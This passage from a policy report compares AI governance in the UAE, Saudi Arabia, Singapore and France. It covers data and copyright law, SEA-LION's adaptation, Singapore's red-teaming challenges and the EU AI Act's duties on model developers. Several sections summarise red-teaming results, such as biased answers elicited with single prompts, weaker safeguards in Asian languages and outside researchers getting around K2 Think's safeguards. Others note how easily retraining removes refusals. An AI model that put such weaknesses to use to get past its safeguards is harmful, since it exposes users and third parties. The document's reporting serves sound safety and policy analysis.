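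K2 Think shows how loosely developers can use the word "sovereign". The first version added Emirati training to Qwen, a Chinese model. For the second, MBZUAI replaced Qwen with K2-V2, the base model it had released in December 2025, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. MBZUAI's announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), calls the result "fully sovereign" but explains that some of the science questions came from Nemotron, a dataset from the American chip company Nvidia. MBZUAI has still removed an important dependence, because it can now change and retrain every layer of the model itself.

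The research company Counterpoint ranked Falcon H1 first in a 2026 index of 170 active models from more than 80 countries. The index scores models on government-led ownership, development from scratch, depth in the local language and large-scale use, so state control raises a model's score. It does not measure safety, and a developer could reach the top without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

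The cost of the models is harder to establish than their size. Saudi Arabia's national strategy aims to attract about $20 billion in data and AI investment by 2030, and the government has announced nearly $15 billion. King & Spalding's examples are all American companies: Microsoft with $2 billion, Groq with $1.5 billion and Salesforce with $500 million. Those sums, like the spending on the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, go mainly to data centres and services, so they are of little use for estimating what either state spent on ALLaM or Falcon.

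### The UAE's principles, data laws and new authority

The UAE has many AI policies and guidelines but few binding duties for developers. A national charter sets out 12 principles, including fairness, privacy, reliability and human control, according to Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government*. Ministers and the emirate of Dubai have published ethics guidelines, Abu Dhabi's health department has its own AI policy, and the financial regulators have issued joint guidelines that Latham & Watkins describes as non-binding. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists no forthcoming AI legislation, though it mentions a government plan to draft laws using AI.

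A 2018 federal decree-law lets the UAE cabinet license AI projects where no rules exist, so the cabinet could in principle attach safety conditions to a licence. Such conditions would suit a government that wants to control individual projects, but they would not give developers a common standard.

The UAE's federal data protection law shows that a binding rule can lead to little regulation in practice. The UAE passed the law in 2021, but by June 2026 it still had not issued the regulations that explain when companies may use personal data or how they must report breaches, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). It also had not clearly named a regulator for private companies. Developers were therefore lightly regulated for about five years, without any repeal or formal grace period.

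The free zones are stricter. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws, extended its data rules in 2023 to cover autonomous systems. Companies there must assess how such systems affect people's data and be open about automated decisions. *A Cabinet, a Court, a Copyright Clause*, by the consultant Tarry Singh, dates the rules' full application to January 2026 and gives fines of $25,000 to $50,000 per violation, more than the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act. But the rules protect personal data, so a model that helped attackers write malicious code could still comply fully. They also probably do not apply to model training at TII or MBZUAI, which are in Abu Dhabi.

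On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It merges the government's AI office, the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator and a data office that never became fully operational. Planning for a merger of three agencies must have begun before the US order against Anthropic, which came two days before the announcement. The authority will propose laws, set standards and check that federal bodies comply. It must also build the country's research capacity and expand its international AI partnerships. Its head is the minister already responsible for AI and the digital economy.

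The government went further on 8 December with a decree-law on AI in federal bodies. Al Bayan (2026), a Dubai newspaper, reports that these bodies must assess and classify a system's risks before and during use, and arrange human review suited to the level of risk. If AI plays a substantial part in a decision with legal effects for a particular person, the body must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security. AI may not replace an official's discretion, and people keep any existing right to appeal.

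These duties are binding, but they apply to users of AI within the state. The decree-law does not cover private companies' use of AI or the free zones. It also exempts systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions and cannot act on their own, so many ordinary chatbots would be exempt. It probably does not cover Falcon's best-known public use, in the TAMM services app, because TAMM belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi and not to the federation.

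The decree-law could still affect developers indirectly. A ministry cannot sensibly classify an AI agent's risks without information from the agent's supplier, so it may start asking the supplier for test results. The cabinet has not yet decided how much evidence it will expect, because the law leaves the general controls to later decisions.

### Saudi guidance and a draft with wider reach

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process to write one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The draft "AI Hub Law" of April 2025, which has not passed, was a plan for foreign "data embassies" despite its name. The main binding rule is the Personal Data Protection Law. SDAIA has been more active in implementing it than the UAE has been with its own data protection law, and in mid-2026 it consulted on standards for the companies that will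 audit and certify compliance.

SDAIA also published AI ethics principles in 2022, two guidelines on generative AI and, in 2026, a national framework for managing AI risk. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes the framework as non-binding but likely to influence later rules.

The framework's method deserves attention because binding rules may inherit it. An organisation rates a risk's likelihood from 1 to 4 and its impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two:

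risk level = likelihood × impact.

"Rare" means a chance below 1 percent a year and scores 1, while "near-certain" means 50 percent or more and scores 4. According to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, scores of 3 to 6 count as medium, 8 to 12 as high and 16 as catastrophic.

This arithmetic works badly for rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 0.9 percent chance each year scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as a minor harm that is almost sure to happen. Over ten years, the chance of that catastrophe grows to nearly 9 percent. A catastrophe is rated red only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of happening within a single year. In SDAIA's worked example, a language model that helps officials draft internal reports has eight risks, all rated medium. The method would give a small yearly chance of mass harm the same rating. An organisation may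 also accept a risk if it stays within agreed limits.

A draft Responsible AI Policy could reach much further. It would apply to public bodies, private companies, charities and individuals who develop, use or publish AI in Saudi Arabia. According to DGA Group, the draft includes risk tiers, registration of systems, audits and ethics labels. Digital Policy Alert also records a testing requirement. The consultation opened in April 2026 and closed on 3 May according to Digital Policy Alert, or in June according to DGA Group.

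If SDAIA adopted the draft with real penalties, HUMAIN would face broader duties than any Indian developer does now. The effect would depend on what the tests covered. Digital Policy Alert says the testing requirement addresses concerns about discrimination, bias and safety, which could include anything from biased hiring to cyberattacks.

Gulf monarchies can write enforceable AI rules when they want to. Qatar's central bank, for example, has binding requirements on how financial institutions manage and oversee AI models. Like the UAE decree-law, however, these requirements govern the use of AI and not its release.

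### The Saudi training-data exception

Saudi Arabia's plainest legal concession to developers is in copyright. A royal decree of 2 February 2026 approved a new Copyright Law, replacing the 2003 law. Article 26(4) lets developers copy works to create AI products and algorithms without the author's permission or payment to the author. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia New Copyright Law Modernises KSA IP Framework* calls it one of the first such exceptions in the Gulf. The UAE's AI rules have no equivalent, and ordinary copyright law governs the use of other people's works there.

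The new Saudi copyright law takes effect 180 days after publication in the official gazette. Baker McKenzie dates publication to 13 February and gives 12 August as the starting date. Reed Smith's *New Saudi Copyright Law* gives 1 August, which is consistent with counting from the decree instead.

The exception has three main conditions, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's New Copyright Law*. The work must have been published legitimately, the developer must have lawfully acquired ownership of the original copy, and the copying must not exceed what the purpose requires. A second Mondaq article adds that the copying must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

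The requirement to own a lawful copy may matter most, because web pages are the largest source of text for most language models, and a company that collects them does not obviously own an original copy of any of them. A company that buys books can meet the requirement easily. According to the second Mondaq article, the exception could still in theory permit scraping. Baker McKenzie expected the implementing regulation to explain how the exception works in practice.

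Developers that meet the law's conditions pay nothing, but the law raises the maximum fine for infringement from 250,000 to 1 million riyals (about $265,000) and the maximum prison sentence from six months to a year, so other developers risk more than before. The exemption from payment is more generous to developers than the EU's rules, which let owners opt out of commercial data mining, and far more generous than India's stalled proposal for compulsory royalties.

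ALLaM, Saudi Arabia's first national model, existed well before the exception, so the new law did not help create it. The law may make the next model cheaper to develop. Authors and publishers bear the loss, and the exception does not change any safety duty.

### When the regulator and the developer share an owner

SDAIA is the clearest example of the conflict of interest. Its legal mandate includes regulating, developing and overseeing AI. One of its agencies writes data rules, and another, the National Center for AI, promotes research and deployment. The national strategy that guides SDAIA sets targets for investment, start-ups and Saudi Arabia's world ranking, so SDAIA would hurt its own results if it delayed a Saudi model.

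HUMAIN is formally separate from SDAIA, but the crown prince chairs both the cabinet and the fund that owns most of HUMAIN. This weakens the usual penalties, because a fine on the company would largely move money from one public account to another. An official who wanted to block one of its releases would have to overrule a company that the crown prince personally launched.

Presight, a company in the G42 group, has helped the UAE government plan how it makes rules. It worked with the cabinet's secretariat and the consultancy PwC on a white paper about using AI to draft and update regulation (Wolfenden, 2026, *UAE Sets Global Benchmark for AI-Led Regulation with New Regulatory Intelligence Model*). Governments everywhere consult technology companies, and the paper concerned lawmaking in general, but G42 also builds models that future rules might restrict.

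In other countries, outside critics can expose such conflicts. In South Korea, a losing company pushed the ministry to publish its scores, and an opposition lawmaker questioned the minister about a possible monopoly. In India, a news agency took OpenAI to court. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable opposition, and both punish some criticism of the state. Pinsent Masons lists the UAE's law against "rumours and cybercrime" among the laws companies should follow when they deploy AI. That law can also discourage journalists and researchers from publicising faults in a national model.

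The free zones are a partial exception. Morgan Lewis reports that the data protection commissioners in the DIFC and in Abu Dhabi's financial zone issue decisions and impose sanctions. The UAE's rulers therefore accept active regulators where foreign investors expect them, but they have not created one for national developers.

State ownership also has an advantage for safety. The rulers of Abu Dhabi could order TII to test a model, delay its release, restrict its weights or stop the project before release, all without parliamentary approval. A democratic government needs a legal power to make a private company delay a model, and it may face a lawsuit.

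But outsiders could rarely check whether such an instruction existed or whether the developer followed it, and the rulers could withdraw it as quickly as they gave it. G42 has published a safety framework, which at least gives outsiders a text to compare with the company's conduct. The framework is voluntary, unlike an order from the owner, and neither gives an injured person any rights.

### Who tests the models

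Model testing is not the declared main task of the public body with the widest AI mandate in either country. Morgan Lewis lists standards, compliance and research among the new UAE authority's functions, but not tests for dangerous abilities. The authority's mandate is broad, so it could add such tests later.

SDAIA is the obvious candidate to do the work of a safety institute in Saudi Arabia, though its risk framework sets no rules for testing models. Riyadh also hosts the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, which UNESCO sponsors. The cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). UNESCO's sponsorship might make the centre more independent than SDAIA, but it would need technical staff and access to unreleased models to do that work.

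MBZUAI ran its own safety tests on K2 Think V2. The outside company Artificial Analysis also evaluated the model, but the results MBZUAI reports from it concern ability, factual errors and openness. The university's tests gave safety rates of 97 to 98 percent in three broad areas. In the fourth, which covers privacy, personal data and physical safety, the rate was 83 percent, and MBZUAI labelled the risk "critical" but still released the model. The developer therefore chose the tests, graded them and decided that the result was good enough, though an independent tester might have reached the same decision.

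### The case for openness and central direction

Saudi officials present the kingdom as a leader in AI governance. At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026, SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, argued that the country had moved beyond adopting AI to helping shape the rules for it (Al-Eqtisadiah, September 2026). An SDAIA adviser, Abdulrahman Al-Habib, said the kingdom had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI. He also said humans are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it (Al-Eqtisadiah, *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

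Al-Habib's view supports regulating users, as most Gulf rules do. But SDAIA's framework also recognises risks that come from the system rather than a person, including models that do things nobody intended. Those risks call for duties on developers. The twelve tools also provide less protection if a company can ignore most of them.

A better argument for central direction is that a single authority reporting to the cabinet can quickly settle disputes over who should enforce the rules, and developers know whom to ask. Before June 2026, several bodies were responsible for AI and data in the UAE, and Morgan Lewis blames this division for unresolved questions about enforcement. But if a single authority underrates a danger, no rival agency has the standing to object, and the mistake affects the whole country.

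MBZUAI argues for openness mainly because it supports reproducible research and community ownership, but there is also a safety case. The university publishes K2 Think V2's training data and code as well as its weights, so researchers abroad can search the data for dangerous material, repeat the safety tests and publish what they find without fear of an Emirati court. Their scrutiny partly makes up for the country's shortage of domestic critics. Soon after the first K2 Think was released, outside researchers found a way around its safeguards.

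But this scrutiny comes only after release, when MBZUAI can no longer recall the weights. Full openness also helps anyone who wants to remove the safeguards, because the training recipe shows how the developer added them. That danger would grow if Gulf developers caught up with China's stronger open-weight models.

Most of the harm from a bad release would also fall outside the country that released the model. A ruler has good reason to keep a national model from harming his own citizens or embarrassing his government, but less reason to worry about a stranger abroad who downloads the weights and uses them against a foreign hospital. State ownership makes it easy for a government to order safety measures, but it does not ensure that the government will want the measures other countries need.

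## Singapore: voluntary rules and public safety testing

Singapore has no general AI law and no frontier developer. It builds its national model, SEA-LION, by adapting foreign open-weight models. The government encourages companies to test their AI systems but rarely requires them to. It also organises safety tests and research meetings that serve both Singapore and other countries.

### Laws against particular harms

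In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Singapore's representatives described their approach as careful in specific high-risk uses and light-touch elsewhere. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work.

Many existing laws apply to AI. An employer that screens applicants with AI will have to follow the Workplace Fairness Act when it takes effect, and police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. *Assurance as Infrastructure* (Lim, 2026) reports that officials issued their first directive under one part of that Act in September 2025, to Meta, over impersonation scams. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google.

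Parliament can act quickly when existing law leaves a gap. In late 2024 it took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising. Lim, a law professor in Singapore, also points to strong enforcement, including penalties of S$1 million over a health-data breach and S$27.45 million against nine financial institutions. These cases are evidence that Singapore's regulators are capable, but neither concerned AI, so they don't show how the regulators would treat a dangerous model.

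Sector regulators add guidance. The central bank consulted on AI risk guidelines for finance in November 2025. The health regulator has relaxed a binding rule by letting selected public hospitals and clinics develop AI medical software without the usual licence and registration. In return, they must notify the regulator before using the software, keep clinicians in charge and attest to their quality systems.

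### Frameworks and AI Verify

Singapore introduced its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in 2020. In January 2026 it added one for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its four parts:

- Choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
- Decide which actions need a person's approval.
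- Test the agent and control which services it can reach.
- Inform and train the people who use it.

AI Verify is a government-developed toolkit that companies can use to check whether their systems are fair and robust, and to document the results. A related programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, matches companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. The government planned to accredit testing companies by the third quarter of 2026, according to Legal 500. Accreditation could make test reports more trustworthy, but it would not require companies to commission them.

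Members of parliament have asked what happens if companies ignore the guidance. In February 2026, one asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to the framework and AI Verify. In May, the opposition member Sylvia Lim asked what would make the agent framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) promised to keep monitoring and adjusting it, but did not say what would trigger a change.

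### Copying works for training

Singapore's most valuable legal concession to developers is a copyright exception. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "computational data analysis", which includes training a model. A developer that gets around a paywall does not have lawful access. The exception covers commercial use, and a copyright owner cannot remove it by contract. Like Japan's exception, it predates ChatGPT and helps foreign companies that train models in the country.

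The exception matters less to SEA-LION than to a model trained from scratch, because foreign companies did most of the copying when they trained the models SEA-LION is adapted from.

### How Singapore builds SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, runs the $52 million SEA-LION project with funding from the National Research Foundation.

The project has changed its foreign base model several times. AI Singapore used Meta's Llama 3 for the second version and built later ones on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. For version 4, it trained Gemma on about 500 billion more tokens and Qwen on about 100 billion more, according to *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026). Version 4.8, from September 2026, adapts Nvidia's Nemotron 3. One model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, and the other has 120 billion and uses 12 billion.

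AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how little computing this required. The smaller model learned from 150 billion additional tokens, so by the same estimate as for the other national models, this stage took

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

LG used more than 500 times as much for K-EXAONE. Both sizes together needed roughly 13,000 GPU hours, including the later stage that turned them into assistants. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that India's ministry quotes for computing abroad, those hours would cost about $33,000 to $40,000. This estimate excludes staff, data, failed experiments and what Nvidia spent on the base models.

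The gains were large for a small outlay. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 63.4, against 49.3 for Nvidia's version. The Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and the Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4.

AI Singapore also inherited a weakness by keeping Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits text into fragments called tokens. It produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser. Singapore can keep using the weights it has downloaded, but it needs foreign companies to keep releasing strong models if it wants cheap successors. Its record of changing suppliers reduces the risk from this dependence.

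### What the model inherits from its base

An adapted model starts with the knowledge of the model it was built from, including any dangerous knowledge the original developer failed to filter out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. SEA-LION therefore probably keeps most of the benefit of any filtering Nvidia did.

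Refusals are more fragile, because further training changes the parameters that produce them. AI Singapore also started from versions that Nvidia had not yet trained as assistants, so SEA-LION had to learn much of this behaviour later. It did so partly from a larger Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters. SEA-LION wrote an answer, and the larger model, the "teacher", indicated which tokens it would have preferred at each step. Training then reduced the difference between the two, which AI Singapore measured with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

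*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that SEA-LION gives to a next token *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the teacher gives to it. The penalty is high when SEA-LION gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. A teacher that refuses dangerous requests can pass on this behaviour, but only if the training includes such requests and the teacher refuses them in the language concerned. AI Singapore describes instruction-following examples and agent tasks, but no separate set of safety examples. Finally, it merged SEA-LION's parameters with those of Nvidia's finished assistants, which may have restored some refusals.

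SEA-HELM includes a safety test of whether a model can identify unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and answers. A score of zero means the model did no better than chance.

| Language | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B | Nvidia 30B (Nano) | SEA-LION 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 | 32.8 | 37.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 | 54.4 | 46.1 |
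| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

Local training can add safety abilities that the base model lacks, as the larger model's Tamil score shows, but it can also weaken existing ones. Both sizes got worse in Indonesian. A shortage of text is an unlikely cause, because Indonesian was among the most heavily weighted languages in the added data. The smaller model also lost almost 11 points in Thai. Because the effects differ so much by language and size, AI Singapore cannot assume that a new version is as safe as its base model or the previous version.

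These scores measure only whether a model recognises a harmful request. The model may still answer it, so the table does not give an attack success rate.

### The red-teaming challenges

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a multilingual red-teaming exercise in late 2024 with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in language, culture and related fields from nine Asian countries looked for biased answers from SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama. The models were tested under code names, and each country was assigned three of them.

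The experts had to write like ordinary users and could send no more than three prompts per attempt. They earned the most points for succeeding with a single prompt. One expert asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, and the model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name.

Participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. They accepted 49.2 percent of the flagged answers in English and 67.2 percent in the regional languages. Participants needed only one prompt to elicit about 86 percent of the accepted cases. A later online round with 308 participants produced another 1,887 accepted cases.

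The results suggest a gap between English and other languages, but the study's design cannot establish its size. The percentages are shares of the answers that participants chose to flag, not of all their attempts. People affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the answers in regional languages, so part of the gap may come from stricter or more knowledgeable graders. The experts may also have written better prompts in their own languages. They tried different prompts on each model, so SEA-LION and Claude cannot be compared fairly.

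In January 2026 IMDA turned to testing AI applications for data leaks. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were again far more secure in English than in local languages. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) also ran a joint test with South Korea on 12 realistic tasks, and reported that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled data.

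These exercises cover weaknesses that English-language testing can easily miss, but they do not measure whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on priorities for AI safety research (Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)). The resulting document, by Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues (2025), grouped the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment.

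A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's IT ministry also contributed. Few AI safety documents have support from such a wide range of American and Chinese developers.

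The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. For open-weight models, the contributors want research on how to test, before release, what a model could do if someone retrained it to cause harm. They also want better ways to make models "unlearn" dangerous abilities and to trace harmful copies. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, such as granting them as few permissions as possible and making sure people can interrupt them.

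The Consensus is a non-binding research agenda. It led to a second meeting and practical advice on agents, but it is harder to tell whether it changed any company's or government's research spending.

SEA-LION shows that a shared priority can be far from normal practice. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore contributed to both the 2026 Consensus and SEA-LION version 4.8, which came out about two months later. *SEA-LION-v4.8* evaluates language, general abilities and the recognition of unsafe content, but does not test what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model for harm. The omission may matter little for cyberattacks or weapons, since anyone can already download and retrain Nvidia's models. It matters more for misuse that depends on fluent Burmese or Tamil, such as scams, because SEA-LION adds most in those languages.

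### Permissive at home, useful abroad

*How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025) argues that smaller countries can gain influence through governance, specialised research and convening. Singapore hosts research centres of both American and Chinese companies, which helps it bring the two sides together. Lim adds that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models through domestic law alone.

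On this view, Singapore gives up little safety by leaving developers alone, because it has no frontier developer to restrain. Its tests and meetings produce knowledge that larger countries can use. Voluntary methods may also make companies more willing to cooperate, since a developer that expects a fine has less reason to offer its model for testing.

Neither red-teaming challenge required developers to fix the weaknesses it found. The first gave developers evidence of weaker safeguards in Asian languages, and the second found a similar weakness a year later. The two tested different products for different harms, so the second result does not prove that developers ignored the first. The 2026 Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

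Singapore's small size does not fully explain the lack of such a duty. Its officials already issue binding directives to Meta, Apple and Google over scams, so they could also require developers that serve Singaporeans to report serious test failures. A developer might leave such a small market, but the scam directives suggest that large companies will accept some obligations there. Officials can also test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, although they would need a legal power to make the developer fix any faults.

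IMDA would face a conflict of interest in enforcing such a duty, because it describes itself as both an economic developer and a regulator. Lim identifies another weakness, which is that Singapore mostly supervises the banks, clinics and employers that use AI. An attacker abroad who uses a powerful model has no local employer or regulator, so cybersecurity agencies or new laws would have to deal with such attacks.

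Companies may find voluntary standards harder to ignore if government buyers, insurers or business customers start to require them. That would put pressure on companies selling AI services in Singapore, but much less on a foreign developer that gives its model weights away.

Ministers have begun to discuss stronger measures. In September 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI would in time need safeguards like those of civil aviation (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). Aviation safety rules are mandatory for airlines, whereas the tools Teo cited, such as AI Verify and the governance frameworks, are voluntary. In October she said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). *Who answers for AI agents?* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a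 month later a junior minister told parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners. The stated aim was to support wider adoption of agents, and such standards could remain voluntary.

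## France and the loosening of the EU AI Act

France, unlike Singapore, is subject to a binding AI law, because the EU's AI Act applies in every member state. In late 2023 the French government tried to keep binding duties on model developers out of that law. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, lobbied for the same thing. National developers' influence on a binding rule is easier to trace here than in any of the Asian or Gulf cases, although the rule the EU adopted is stricter than any of theirs.

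### The campaign of 2023

The European Commission designed its original proposal mainly around risky uses of AI. In June 2023, two months after Mistral was founded, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation (general-purpose) models.

Mistral had only 22 employees but very good connections, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and had called for more regulation in that role. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) adds that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer, with O in charge of EU relations.

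Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications of AI models, not the models themselves, and the German government adopted this argument.

The negotiations broke down on 9 November. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early after France, Germany and Italy turned against regulating foundation models (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2023). Later that month the three governments set out their position in a joint paper.

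The timing and the shared arguments are good evidence that the start-ups influenced their governments. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had made a point one week and heard the state announce something based on it the next week. It is harder to know whether the governments would have accepted Parliament's text without this lobbying, because Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were also campaigning against the text and both governments wanted an AI industry anyway.

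Mistral's interests were not purely French either. In February 2024, about two months after the final deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in the company. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing of the investment alone does not show that it had.

### What the governments asked for and got

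Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, describing its size, intended use, limits and test results. A public body could check the cards, but penalties would come only later, if developers repeatedly broke the codes of conduct and a review supported sanctions.

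| The three governments' request | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of untested legal norms | Legal duties, with a voluntary code as one way to meet them |
| A model card for every foundation model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| No stricter tier for some models | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| No sanctions at first | Fines, available from August 2026 |

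The three governments formally lost most of these points, but Parliament also gave up a great deal. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and limited the heavier ones to models above a compute threshold. In March 2024, the group believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded that threshold.

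The compromise therefore spared both European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the heavier duties at first. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also satisfied.

### The duties on general-purpose models

According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's AI Office generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the estimates given earlier, South Korea's K-EXAONE and the Emirates' Falcon 180B would both qualify if their developers offered them in the EU.

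Every developer of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk.

The Act places further duties on developers of models above its 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Systemic risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

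A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary and brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to MLex (2025). Aleph Alpha also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, while Meta and the main Chinese developers did not sign (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki). Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act, but have to prove it in some other way.

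The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which in effect gave developers a one-year grace period. The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). A developer with €1 billion in turnover could be fined €30 million, about 1,500 times South Korea's maximum. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

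### Which duties bind Mistral

Mistral's models are general-purpose, so the basic duties apply to them. Mistral classifies Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", without the systemic-risk label. It gives the Medium 3 family the same classification.

The classification of Medium 3.5, from April 2026, may be a close call. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes it as a dense model, meaning that it uses all 128 billion parameters for every token. It would therefore reach the threshold after

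10^25 / (6 × 1.28 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^13 tokens,

or 13 trillion. For a far smaller model, Ministral 3 3B, Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

Large 4, the company's newest flagship, has a better chance of crossing the line. It has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If these ran at the speed assumed earlier for South Korea's B200 chips, they would perform 10^25 operations in

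10^25 / (3,800 × 1.8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or 17 days. With slower 16-bit arithmetic the run would take about five weeks, still short for a flagship model. But the main training run would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, three times what LG used for K-EXAONE. Later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, would add to the total. Large 4 could thus be the first Mistral model with the stricter duties, though these figures alone cannot settle it. Open weights would not exempt it.

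Mistral did some of the relevant safety work. It opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and held back the weights for about three weeks while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attacked a version with weaker moderation. Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average. That figure does not cover deliberately retrained copies.

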